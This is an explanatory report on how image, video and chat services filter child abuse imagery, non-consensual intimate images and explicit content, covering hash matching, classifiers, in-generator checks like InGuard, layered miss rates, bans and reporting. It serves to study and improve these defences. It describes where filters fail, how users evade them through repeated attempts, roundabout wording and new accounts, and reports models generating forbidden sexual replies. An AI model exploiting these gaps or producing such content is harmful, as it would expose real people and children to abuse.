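Services that accept pictures need to check them before the generator uses them. The oldest check compares the upload with known abuse images using perceptual hashes. To make a hash, the software shrinks the picture, measures its pattern of light and dark, and turns the result into a string of bits (256 in Meta's PDQ). Resizing or compressing a photograph changes only a few bits, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about half. The software reports a match if few enough bits differ, usually no more than about 31 for PDQ.

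Microsoft's PhotoDNA checks images against hashes of known abuse material, and YouTube's CSAI Match does the same for video. According to OpenAI's guide, a developer needs both matching software and a list of hashes to match against, and not every supplier provides both. NCMEC offers hash lists of known abuse images, including one for AI-generated material.

Larger services also run a classifier to detect new abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes checking uploads with both hash matching and a classifier. The hashes come from OpenAI's child safety team and a library maintained by Thorn, which also supplied the classifier. Services that produce only text need these checks too, because users can upload abuse images and ask for detailed written descriptions of them, as OpenAI found on ChatGPT.

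OpenAI's general moderation model cannot score images for sexual content involving minors. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model returns a score of 0 for that category when a developer sends an image without text. A careless developer could mistake that 0 for a finding that no child is present. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child sexual abuse material to this model, and offers a separate image classifier to organisations it has approved.

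Software can also estimate the age of the person in the photograph and refuse to sexualise anyone who may be under 18. Since the estimate is rough, the operator has to set the cut-off well above 18. Suppose the estimates are off by 2.75 years on average, the figure for the leading algorithm in NIST's tests, and follow a bell curve centred on the true age. The software would then estimate a 17-year-old to be 18 or older about 39% of the time. With a cut-off of 25, it would accept a 17-year-old about 1% of the time, but also reject about 61% of 24-year-olds. The errors would probably be larger for real uploads, which are often darker, taken at a sharper angle or more heavily filtered than NIST's test photographs.

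Detecting whether an upload shows a real person is harder still. Face-recognition software can compare the upload with stored pictures of celebrities and politicians, but those pictures don't include the colleague in the earlier example, and a database of everyone's faces would be a serious privacy problem. The cautious solution is to treat every realistic face in an upload as a real person's and refuse to make sexual edits. This wrongly blocks a user who wants to edit a realistic but invented character made with another generator.

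An operator might try to spare that user with a detector that separates photographs from synthetic images. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that such detectors can be less reliable on harmful images. One detector, SPAI, which was trained on harmless scenes, gave synthetic images an average score of 87.6% when they were harmless and 79.9% when they showed extreme sexual, violent or other harmful content. A version trained further on pictures from social media averaged 81.4% on the harmless images and 97.3% on the harmful ones. The weakness is therefore fixable, but knowing that an image is synthetic would not settle the question, because it can still depict a real person.

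Finally, a filter has to consider the photograph and the instruction together, because each can be harmless alone but express a forbidden request when combined. Ant Group built test cases of this kind. On the part of the benchmark that contains these and other disguised requests, Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 32% of the forbidden cases and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B missed 73%. Ant Group's own 8-billion-parameter filter missed 8%, though its developers had trained it on similarly built cases.

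### Checking the finished picture

Output filters can catch what a request filter cannot, such as nudity that the user never asked for. Stable Diffusion's original safety checker, released with the model in 2022, compared each finished picture with 17 stored concepts. It used CLIP, a model that gives text and images comparable embeddings. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black image instead. Three more concepts described young children. Matching one of these did not block a picture, but it made the checker slightly stricter about the first 17.

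The developers published the embeddings of the concepts but not the words themselves. Later in 2022, Javier Rando and colleagues worked out what the words were likely to be and found that all 17 were sexual, so the checker ignored gore. The checker is now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use it as a baseline. Its black square remains the standard example of a filter that gives the user no explanation.

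NudeNet, which many of the erasure studies use, is instead an object detector that locates individual body parts, according to *KidsNanny* (2026), a study of content filtering for child safety. It draws a box around each part, with a label and a confidence score. The operator decides which labels count, so it is easy to permit a bare belly and block genitals. Because its results depend on that choice, NudeNet has no single accuracy, which is why the erasure studies' counts were so hard to compare. Because it detects only body parts, it can also miss a sexual act between people who are mostly covered.

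Q16 detects a wider range of content than NudeNet but classifies it in less detail. Schramowski and two colleagues published it in 2022 and named it after the sixteenth question in a standard checklist for datasets, about whether the data might be offensive or cause anxiety. It also relies on CLIP. Its developers used pictures that people had rated for moral acceptability to learn two embeddings, one for acceptable pictures and one for inappropriate ones. Q16 checks which embedding a new picture is closer to. It can flag a mutilated body, but its result doesn't distinguish between gore and sex, so researchers often run both NudeNet and Q16. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), for example, used NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for violence and other disturbing content when labelling generated images.

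The newer moderation models score several kinds of harm at once:

- OpenAI's model dates from September 2024 and is based on GPT-4o, as OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explains. For images it scores sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three kinds of self-harm.
- Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifies conversations that may include pictures, using a list of hazards.
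- Google's filter, which *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) introduces, covers sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content in both photographs and synthetic images. The operator supplies a written policy, and the model's probability for the answer "yes, this image violates it" becomes the score.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran the best recent independent test of such filters on AI-generated pictures. They produced 1,500 images with five open models. Eight people rated them, with at least four ratings for each image, and the researchers compared those ratings with the results of three filters at a threshold of 0.5. One of the filters was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. The study reports precision, the share of flags that were correct, and the table converts it to approximate wrongful-flag rates:

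| Filter | Sexual images missed | Other images wrongly flagged as sexual | Violent images missed | Other images wrongly flagged as violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 69.6% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 3% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 29.3% | 5% | 36.6% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma | 79.9% | 25% | 62.8% | 13% |

Two things partly explain OpenAI's high miss rate for sexual images. First, raters had called almost a third of these images only mildly sexual, but the study still counted them as misses if the filter didn't flag them. Even if every image that OpenAI's model caught was a stronger one, though, it missed more than half of the stronger ones. The threshold is the better explanation. Given one sexual image and one other image at random, the model scored the sexual one higher 92% of the time, the best result of the three filters. A lower threshold would have caught far more sexual images,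 so developers can mostly fix this problem themselves.

ShieldGemma's scores for sexual content were no better than chance, although Google had reported that ShieldGemma 2 found 89.7% of explicit images in an internal test. Google's warning about the wording of the policy suggests that the set-up may partly explain the poor result.

Ant Group's tests support that suspicion. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are actually forbidden) with the share of forbidden images found. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that does badly on either measure scores low.

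| Model | Pornographic images (F1) | Violent images (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard, 8-billion-parameter version | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.849 | 0.672 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.801 | 0.895 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.727 | 0.739 |

ShieldGemma 2 came last on pornography in this test but scored well above chance. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both general-purpose models, so newer models may do better. Ant Group's first place deserves some caution because the company ran the test and had trained its filter on related data. On UnsafeBench, a broader set of harmful images, the open model GuardReasoner-VL beat Ant Group's filter by 0.842 to 0.788.

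Meta's own figures for Llama Guard 4 are lower, but they measure a different task: judging whether a chatbot's reply to a conversation containing pictures was safe. The company's model card, which NVIDIA republishes, gives averages over 13 kinds of hazard. The filter caught 41% of unsafe replies when there was one picture and 61% when there were several, and it wrongly flagged 9% of safe replies in both cases.

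Output filters for text can act too late when a service shows a chatbot's reply word by word. A developer can ask OpenAI for moderation scores along with the reply, but the scores arrive only when the whole reply is complete, after the user has already seen any explicit text. The developer can instead hold the reply back until the scores arrive, or send it for checking in sections.

### What video adds

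A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures. Running an image filter on all of them takes a lot of computing power, so a service may check only a sample. If it checks one frame every second, an explicit moment that lasts a quarter of a second has a 75% chance of falling between two checks. Checking more frames catches more of these moments but creates more chances for a wrongful flag. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless frames, and its mistakes were independent, checking ten frames per clip would flag about 10% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the mistakes would tend to occur together and the actual share would be lower.

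A filter that scores video one frame at a time cannot measure movement, so it may also miss plainly sexual motion when each frame shows only people close together. Sound needs a separate check. OpenAI's moderation model does not classify audio, so a developer who relies on it has to transcribe any speech and send the text separately, and a transcript leaves out sounds that aren't words.

Matching is the more reliable method for known abuse videos. For new material, Google's Content Safety API ranks images and videos by how likely they are to contain child sexual abuse material, so that human reviewers see the most urgent first.

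### InGuard: checking inside the generator

The filters described so far sit outside the generator. This wastes computation, because a separate model has to interpret the request from scratch, and an output filter can reject a picture only after the generator has produced it. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, instead puts three checks inside the generator without changing the generator's own weights.

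InGuard grades a request using the embeddings that the generator already makes from it. It averages the embeddings of all the words and passes the result to a small network, which gives one grade from 0 to 5 for pornography and another for gore. It also checks for five copyrighted characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. The system blocks the worst requests, alters the risky ones and leaves the rest alone.

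The embeddings come from a large text encoder, which helps a very small classifier do well. The small classifier assigned the correct pornography grade to 93.0–93.8% of requests, depending on the generator. Two separate text classifiers, each more than ten times its size, graded 90.7% and 89.2% correctly.

**Altering risky requests.** For these requests, InGuard tries to find the words responsible and weaken their forbidden meaning. It has stored embeddings for 34 concepts in English and Chinese, 13 of them sexual. It replaces one word of the request at a time, computes the embedding again, and measures how much of the remaining meaning lies outside the forbidden concepts. If that amount is unusually large, the missing word was probably the source of the trouble. Dividing it by the average for the other words gives a ratio *r*, and the system then computes:

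γ = σ[(*r* − 1 − α) / τ]

new embedding = (1 − γ) × original + γ × cleaned

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The cleaned embedding is the original one with the forbidden directions removed. The setting α determines how unusual a word must be, and τ determines how sharply the treatment changes around that point. (InGuard allows a different τ on each side.)

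With invented settings of α = 0.05 and τ = 0.02, a word with a ratio of 1.10 gets γ = σ(2.5), or about 0.92, so it loses most of its forbidden meaning. A word with a ratio of 1.02 gets about 0.18 and changes little. An earlier method, SAFREE, made an all-or-nothing decision for each word, so a tiny difference in score could lead it to erase a harmless word or keep a harmful one.

This step often fails when used alone. Among flagged requests that would have produced an unsafe picture, it made the result safe in 29.9% to 67.6% of cases across five generators. SAFREE did worse on all five, at 21.4% to 58.2%. A result counted as safe if the forbidden content was gone, even if the picture differed from the request in other ways.

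**Inspecting the picture midway.** The last check catches some of what remains. The generators in the study use flow matching, so the network predicts a velocity at each step. If *t* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, the program can jump straight to an estimate of the result:

estimated result = current value + (1 − *t*) × velocity

If *t* is 0.4 and one value in the grid is currently 0.3 with a velocity of 0.5, the estimate for that value is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The estimate takes almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed the velocity, and it shows a recognisable scene while the grid is still mostly noise. A classifier checks the estimate at or slightly before the halfway point and stops the process if it finds forbidden content. Its F1 was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a similar classifier run on the finished picture.

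Wang and colleagues compared the whole system with an ordinary pair of filters, one for requests and one for finished pictures. The safety rate is the share of requests that did not end in an unsafe picture. Disturbance is the share of harmless requests that the system blocked or noticeably changed.

| Generator | Safety rate, no filter | Safety rate, ordinary filters | Safety rate, InGuard | Disturbance, ordinary filters | Disturbance, InGuard |
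|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

InGuard's most important result is that it disturbed 57.5–73.5% fewer harmless requests than ordinary filters, whose safety rates were almost as high. InGuard's safety rate was 97.9–98.8%, but this measure counts every blocked request as safe, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. When InGuard stopped a request midway, it also saved 50–55.6% of the denoising steps. That saving doesn't apply to requests that pass, and the figure excludes the time InGuard's own checks take.

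InGuard will probably perform less well in practice. The team that built it also built the benchmark, a set of 10,000 requests called RevGen, using the same process that produced the training data for its classifiers. The ordinary filters used a compact text classifier rather than a large language model, and the team did not match their blocking thresholds to InGuard's, which could explain some of the reduction in disturbance. The safety rates also combine pornography and gore with cartoon characters. The team leaves deliberately disguised requests to future work, so the results mostly apply to users who ask openly.

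InGuard also needs access to the generator's internal calculations. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a small app that buys pictures from another company's service usually does not, so it has to rely on filters outside the model.

### Block, rewrite or alter?

Once a filter has flagged a request, the service can block it, rewrite it, or let generation continue and alter the embeddings or the picture. OpenAI used rewriting in DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. ChatGPT expanded the user's request into a longer description and removed the names of public figures before passing it on. A rewriter for sexual content might turn "a naked man on a beach" into "a man in swimming trunks on a beach".

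| Response | What the user sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A refusal or a black picture | A harmless request produces nothing, and repeated refusals reveal where the threshold is |
| Rewrite the words | A picture of a milder request | The new wording loses something the user legitimately wanted, or the generator adds nudity anyway |
| Alter the embeddings | A picture that resembles the request, often with added clothing | The forbidden content survives, or an unrelated detail changes |
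| Alter the picture | The requested scene with part of it blurred or replaced | The program misses the harmful region or spoils a harmless one |

Rewriting a request is easier to check than altering its embedding, because the result is ordinary language. A company can log the new wording, test it with another filter and show it to the user. Nobody can read an altered embedding, so when InGuard changes a harmless request, the user sees only an odd picture. *Disciplined Diffusion* argues for silent changes because they make a filter harder to probe, but they also leave honest users unable to tell whether a safety measure or a bad generator caused the odd result.

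For ambiguous requests about invented adults, altering or rewriting is usually better than refusing, since a mistake removes some detail and not the whole picture. It is a poor choice when the request concerns a child or a real person who hasn't agreed. Someone who asks for a naked picture of a colleague and receives one of her in a swimsuit still has a sexualised picture of her. A clear refusal avoids that and leaves the company with a clear record of what the user tried to do.

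## How do companies combine the safeguards in a public product?

Companies usually run several safeguards in sequence, so that a later one can stop what an earlier one missed, and then act against accounts that keep trying to get past them. The combination can work much better than any single safeguard. When OpenAI tested its April 2026 image model on requests designed to break its rules, 22% of the resulting pictures broke them, but the filters would have stopped about 96% of those. An extra safeguard adds little protection if it misses the same things as the others. Some product decisions, such as letting people edit photographs of strangers, also raise the risk even if the model and filters stay the same.

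### How miss rates combine

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for forbidden images. Its request filter misses 10% of them, and the generator produces a forbidden image for each of the 100 that get through. If the output filter also misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the request filter's, the service delivers 10 forbidden images. If the two filters tend to make the same mistakes, and the output filter misses half of the 100 images, the service delivers 50.

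A company has to run the request filter and the output filter on the same cases to count how many get past both. Testing each filter separately does not give that number. An output filter that misses 100 of 1,000 forbidden pictures has a 10% miss rate whether the request filter also missed 10 or 50 of the requests behind those 100 pictures.

Some overlap arises because certain requests are hard for any filter. Suppose half of the 1,000 requests use plain words, and each filter misses 2% of them. The other half use roundabout language, and each filter misses 18%. Both filters still miss 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each half, the service delivers 500 × 0.02² + 500 × 0.18² = 16.4 images, not 10. In general:

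chance that both miss = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two filters tend to fail on the same requests. Here it is 0.0064, which accounts for the extra 6.4 images per 1,000.

Similar training data increases this overlap. Both filters will probably miss a slang term or drawing style that is absent from their training data, and if the same people labelled both sets of examples, both filters learn those people's mistakes. Different companies can also share weaknesses because, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful" of classifiers to find new child abuse images. A picture that one service misses may therefore get past the next. OpenAI's classifier missed images of Black children more often, and a second classifier trained on the same case files would do little to correct this.

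Layers overlap less when they use different evidence, such as the words of the request, the finished picture or a list of known files.

### OpenAI's results with and without the filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for how much the safeguards overlap. OpenAI wrote requests meant to produce many kinds of forbidden images, including sexual and violent ones, and let the model draw them. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined which images were forbidden. OpenAI then checked which of those each layer of safeguards would have caught. It tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws.

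| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 forbidden pictures and the prompt layer missed 156. If those mistakes had been independent, about 20 pictures would have got past both layers (87 × 156 / 685), but 27 did. In thinking mode, the same calculation predicts 56, and 58 got through. The layers' mistakes therefore overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, possibly because one layer could use the picture itself.

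The model's own safeguards overlapped much more with the filters. In thinking mode, the model turned many forbidden requests into acceptable pictures, which cut the share of forbidden pictures by about 70%, but the share that got past every safeguard hardly changed. If the filters had still missed 3.9% of forbidden pictures, about 18 would have got through in thinking mode instead of 58. The model had mostly prevented pictures that the filters would have caught anyway, leaving the ones that were harder to catch.

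The true failure rate may be higher than these figures, because the grader may miss the same forbidden pictures as the filters and count them as safe. OpenAI also left out the wrongful-block rate, which it had published for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the filters have become more accurate or merely stricter.

OpenAI published results by category in September 2026 for the two models in Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as the baseline:

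| Requests and model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Sexual, Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore, Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |
| Violence and gore, Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
| Violence and gore, Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |

Most of the violent requests produced an acceptable picture, but nearly all the sexual ones were blocked. The service therefore depends heavily on its filters for sexual content, and a fault in them would probably do more damage there than with gore.

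The improvement on sexual content is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 requests, for which Images 2.0 would have shown four forbidden pictures, Flare two and Sunburst one. OpenAI says none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown was statistically significant.

OpenAI's results give no separate failure rate for two of the most serious kinds of content, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and sexual content involving minors. Compromising pictures of real people are grouped in an "other" category with religious satire and attempts to trick the model. OpenAI says US law forbids tests for sexual content involving minors, even with simulated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which may explain why it has published no rate for that content.

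### What the other companies have published

Google, xAI, Meta and Midjourney have described similar safeguards, but the documents below contain less evidence about how well those safeguards work on pictures. Their entries date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the companies' current products may differ.

| Company | Safeguards described | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Checks on requests, uploads and finished pictures; account bans | Rates of forbidden pictures, by category |
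| Google | Filters that developers can adjust, including one for sexual content; fixed blocks for child safety | For Gemini 3 Pro, changes since the previous model |
| xAI | A policy against pornographic likenesses of real people and the sexualisation of children; filters on some requests | For Grok 4, rates for text requests only |
| Meta | Filters on requests and replies in its Meta AI assistant | None in its 2024 description |
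| Midjourney | A ban on adult content and gore; automated moderation | None in its guidelines |

Google's results are hard to use because they give only the change in the failure rate. An improvement of ten percentage points could mean a fall from 12% to 2% or from 40% to 30%, and the first product would be far safer than the second. Users can learn what a company forbids from a policy such as xAI's or Midjourney's, but not how often its software enforces the rule.

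XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* includes outside tests of Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model from November 2025, and Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance. On T2ISafety, a benchmark of unsafe requests, Google's model produced safe results 52% of the time and ByteDance's 40%. Google's model tended to change a request into something milder. Seedream either blocked the request or, when its filters failed, often produced a highly toxic image, so its failures were more harmful. Google's 52% can't be compared with OpenAI's 99% because the tests used different requests and graders.

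Video needs the same layers of checks at more points. OpenAI described checks for Sora 2, its 2025 video generator, that cover the request, the frames, a transcript of the sound, a written description of the scene and the comments under a video. Comments are worth checking because users can use them to sexualise a harmless clip of a real person.

Smaller companies can get some of these layers from other organisations. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, runs a hash-matching service called Image Intercept, which OpenAI recommends to eligible small businesses because it takes little technical skill to install. OpenAI's own CSAM classifier is free, but an organisation must first have a way to review and report flagged pictures, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains. ROOST makes free online-safety tools, including Coop,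 which handles both reviewing and reporting.

### Acting on the account

Most filters check one request or picture at a time. A log of each account's requests and the filters' decisions lets a company notice someone who makes twenty slightly different attempts at the same forbidden picture. The company can also examine old conversations with models that are too slow and expensive to run on every request, and search those conversations again after it discovers a new kind of abuse.

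Human reviewers can examine the context before a company punishes anyone. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes combining automated systems with human review. But for child safety, OpenAI says its experts review material only when a classifier has flagged it. These reviewers can correct wrongful flags, but they don't see material the classifier missed.

User reports can reveal those misses, but they come late. A woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her may not know that the picture exists or, if she finds it, which service produced it. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and a signed record of origin to its pictures, which can help trace them to its products. Other software may strip the record, and neither the record nor the watermark shows whether the person in the picture consented.

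Penalties limit the number of attempts a person can make. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it bans anyone who tries to upload or generate CSAM, and since November 2026 ChatGPT has also used the milder warning and 24-hour pause described earlier. Many people reach OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. In those cases, OpenAI notifies the app's developer, who can ban the user. OpenAI also bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent problem.

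A ban works only if the person cannot easily come back. In the earlier example, closing an account after five attempts limited the user's chance of success to about 5%. Ten new accounts raise that to about 40%. OpenAI has a team that looks for banned users who return, but the company has not said how many the team finds.

Automatic bans also affect users who have done nothing wrong. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of a fashion designer's harmless requests, 100 requests will produce about five blocks, enough to close the account under the same rule. A sensible system would give a doubtful swimwear request much less weight than an upload that matches a known abuse image, and a person would review doubtful requests before they led to a ban.

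### Reports to NCMEC

US companies must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they learn of it on their services, and NCMEC passes reports to the police. OpenAI says it reports both uploads and requests. When it finds evidence that a child is still being abused, it investigates further and sends a supplementary report for priority handling.

NCMEC counted 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, but just over 7,000 of them by the middle of the year, so nearly 60,000 must have arrived in the second half. Offenders are unlikely to have become eight times as active in six months. Much of the increase probably reflects the wider reporting mentioned earlier, which also began to include uploads of existing abuse images.

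NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it had gathered from elsewhere to train AI. Those reports contained no information about what Amazon's customers had asked an image generator to draw.

A single company's total can be equally hard to interpret. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. ChatGPT gained many users over that year, and OpenAI may have become better at finding abuse. The average report also went from covering more than three pieces of content to about one, so the report counts for the two periods are not directly comparable.

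Report counts help with planning by showing how much work reaches NCMEC and the police and which companies it comes from, but they don't measure how often a generator produced an illegal picture. A company may report a request that its filter blocked, while a service that never looks for abuse, or a person running an open-weight model at home, may report nothing. To learn about failures, outsiders would need separate counts of forbidden requests, blocked pictures and delivered pictures, and the total number of requests.

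A large number of reports does not necessarily help investigators. According to Bloomberg, Amazon's reports did not include where the material came from, so the police had little to act on. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends laws and company practices that would let investigators act on reports more quickly. A short report that identifies the account, the file and the time may help a child more than thousands of reports without those details.

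### How product choices change the risk

Two services can use the same model and produce very different amounts of abuse, because each company also chooses who can use the model and what they can do with it.

Letting people upload photographs of others probably adds the most risk of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), because it exposes private individuals as well as celebrities. When Midjourney introduced a tool for editing uploaded pictures in October 2024, it first limited the tool to yearly subscribers, people who had subscribed monthly for at least a year, and people who had already made 10,000 images. OpenAI went further when it launched Sora 2. Users could not upload realistic pictures of people at first, and they could put a living person in a video only if that person had recorded a likeness and agreed to share it. These rules give the service direct evidence of consent, which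 a filter cannot find in a picture, but they also prevent harmless uses, such as restoring a photograph of a dead grandparent.

If a generator publishes its results automatically, as Grok did in replies on X, a single failure can humiliate someone in front of a large audience before anybody reports it. When results are private, the user has to take another step to share them. However, public results let other people see and report abuse. Midjourney shows most users' pictures publicly by default, which is reasonable for invented scenes but much riskier for photographs of real people. A company could keep edits of real people private and still have a public gallery for everything else.

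A free account costs nothing to replace, so a ban does little to stop a determined user. Midjourney suspended its free trials in March 2023, citing high demand and abuse of the trials. Requiring payment makes a banned account more expensive to replace and may help identify the user. It won't stop everyone, because some people already pay for apps that digitally undress people in photographs.

Faster generation gives users more chances to get explicit output past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says its faster model can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. At that rate, 100 attempts take ten minutes. Slowing down an account after several blocked requests would reduce this risk without affecting most other users.

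A company can offer the same model with looser filters. When OpenAI made GPT-4o's image generator available to developers in April 2025, it let them choose between standard moderation and a less restrictive setting. A developer who chooses the looser setting takes on more of the work of checking pictures, and the app's users may not know which setting it uses.

Even a low failure rate leads to regular failures when people make enough requests. OpenAI says people make 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. If one request in 100,000 were an attempt to get sexual content as determined as those in the company's tests, there would be 40,000 such attempts a week. At a failure rate of 0.5%, about 200 of them would produce forbidden pictures.

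## How do services that allow adult content keep it from minors?

Services that allow adult content mostly estimate each user's age and give a stricter version to anyone who seems to be under 18. These estimates are often wrong. At one point OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Doubts about its accuracy contributed to the company's decision to shelve erotic chats in ChatGPT. Checking a passport is more accurate, but adults then have to hand over sensitive data to read something lawful.

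### Who allows what

Some companies ban explicit content for everyone. Midjourney bans it in images, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids erotic chats with its Claude models. As head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman said in October 2025 that the company would not offer simulated erotica. A ban is the simplest rule to enforce because the service doesn't need to know anyone's age. But it denies adults lawful fiction, and some of them will go to smaller companies with weaker safeguards.

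xAI is much more permissive. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which is known for a "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said in January 2026 that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as an R-rated film would, but not of real people. (Grok's photo editing broke the second half of that rule on a large scale.) The main argument for permission is that adults can already buy erotic novels and films, so a chatbot has no reason to be stricter than a bookshop.

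OpenAI planned an adult mode that would write erotica but not generate pornographic images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This limit makes sense for safety because a model that can generate realistic nudity can also produce a fake nude image of a colleague that people could mistake for a real photograph. Text can still sexualise a child or a real person, so a text-only service needs filters for both.

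### OpenAI's planned adult mode

OpenAI loosened its written rules on erotica in February 2025, calling the change a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and was confident that it could keep minors out.

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to early 2026. In January it briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI, whose members unanimously objected, The Decoder reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access them. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI told the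 council that it would go ahead anyway.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again. It still believed in the principle but needed more time to get the experience right, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. Later that month it shelved the project indefinitely, telling the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

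The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other problems. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to make the models produce such content reliably. Models trained on sexual material also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to its reputation.

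Better age checks would keep more children out, but they would not stop adults from becoming dependent on the chatbot or prevent the model from adding incest to an ordinary love scene. OpenAI could therefore have good reasons not to launch even if its age checks were perfect.

ChatGPT still had no adult mode in December 2026. In August, OpenAI described an extra filter intended to stop graphic erotic content from reaching any user, including adults. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the project had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica.

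### Moderating a conversation

An image filter can examine a finished picture, but the meaning of a sentence in a chat may depend on earlier messages. If a user says in the third message that a character is 16, a love scene with that character that would be acceptable between adults is forbidden in the fortieth, even though the fortieth message doesn't mention age.

A moderator that scores each message separately will miss a character's age if it was given in an earlier message. Rereading the whole conversation after every message can catch it, but this means processing *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages for a chat of *n* messages, or 820 instead of 40 for a 40-message chat. A service can save money by checking only the last ten messages, but then it loses an age given before those. A sensible compromise is to keep a short record of facts that affect the rules, such as each character's age and whether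 a character is a real person.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell what the user means. A user who writes "I'm 15" may be stating their age, writing dialogue or joking. Treating every such line as fact would restrict adult novelists, while treating them all as fiction would ignore children who have told the service their age. An image filter rarely has to separate the user from the character.

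Checking replies in blocks, as described earlier, delays text that would otherwise appear word by word. If the model writes 50 words a second and the service checks every 100 words, the user waits two seconds for the first block, plus the time the check takes. Smaller blocks shorten the wait but give the filter less context, so it may mistake the start of a hospital scene for the start of a sex scene.

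OpenAI's published tests only partly cover these difficulties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives scores for hard conversations based on real use. The company ran the tests without its outside filters, so they measure only the model's own behaviour:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden sexual replies, general rules | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
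| Forbidden replies about sexual content involving minors | 6.1% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Forbidden sexual replies, stricter rules for under-18s | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The rise from 3.0% to 8.6% was statistically significant. In discussing it, OpenAI mentions its extra filter against graphic erotica but doesn't report how much the filter catches. Ordinary conversations should fail far less often, because the company chose cases that earlier models had handled badly.

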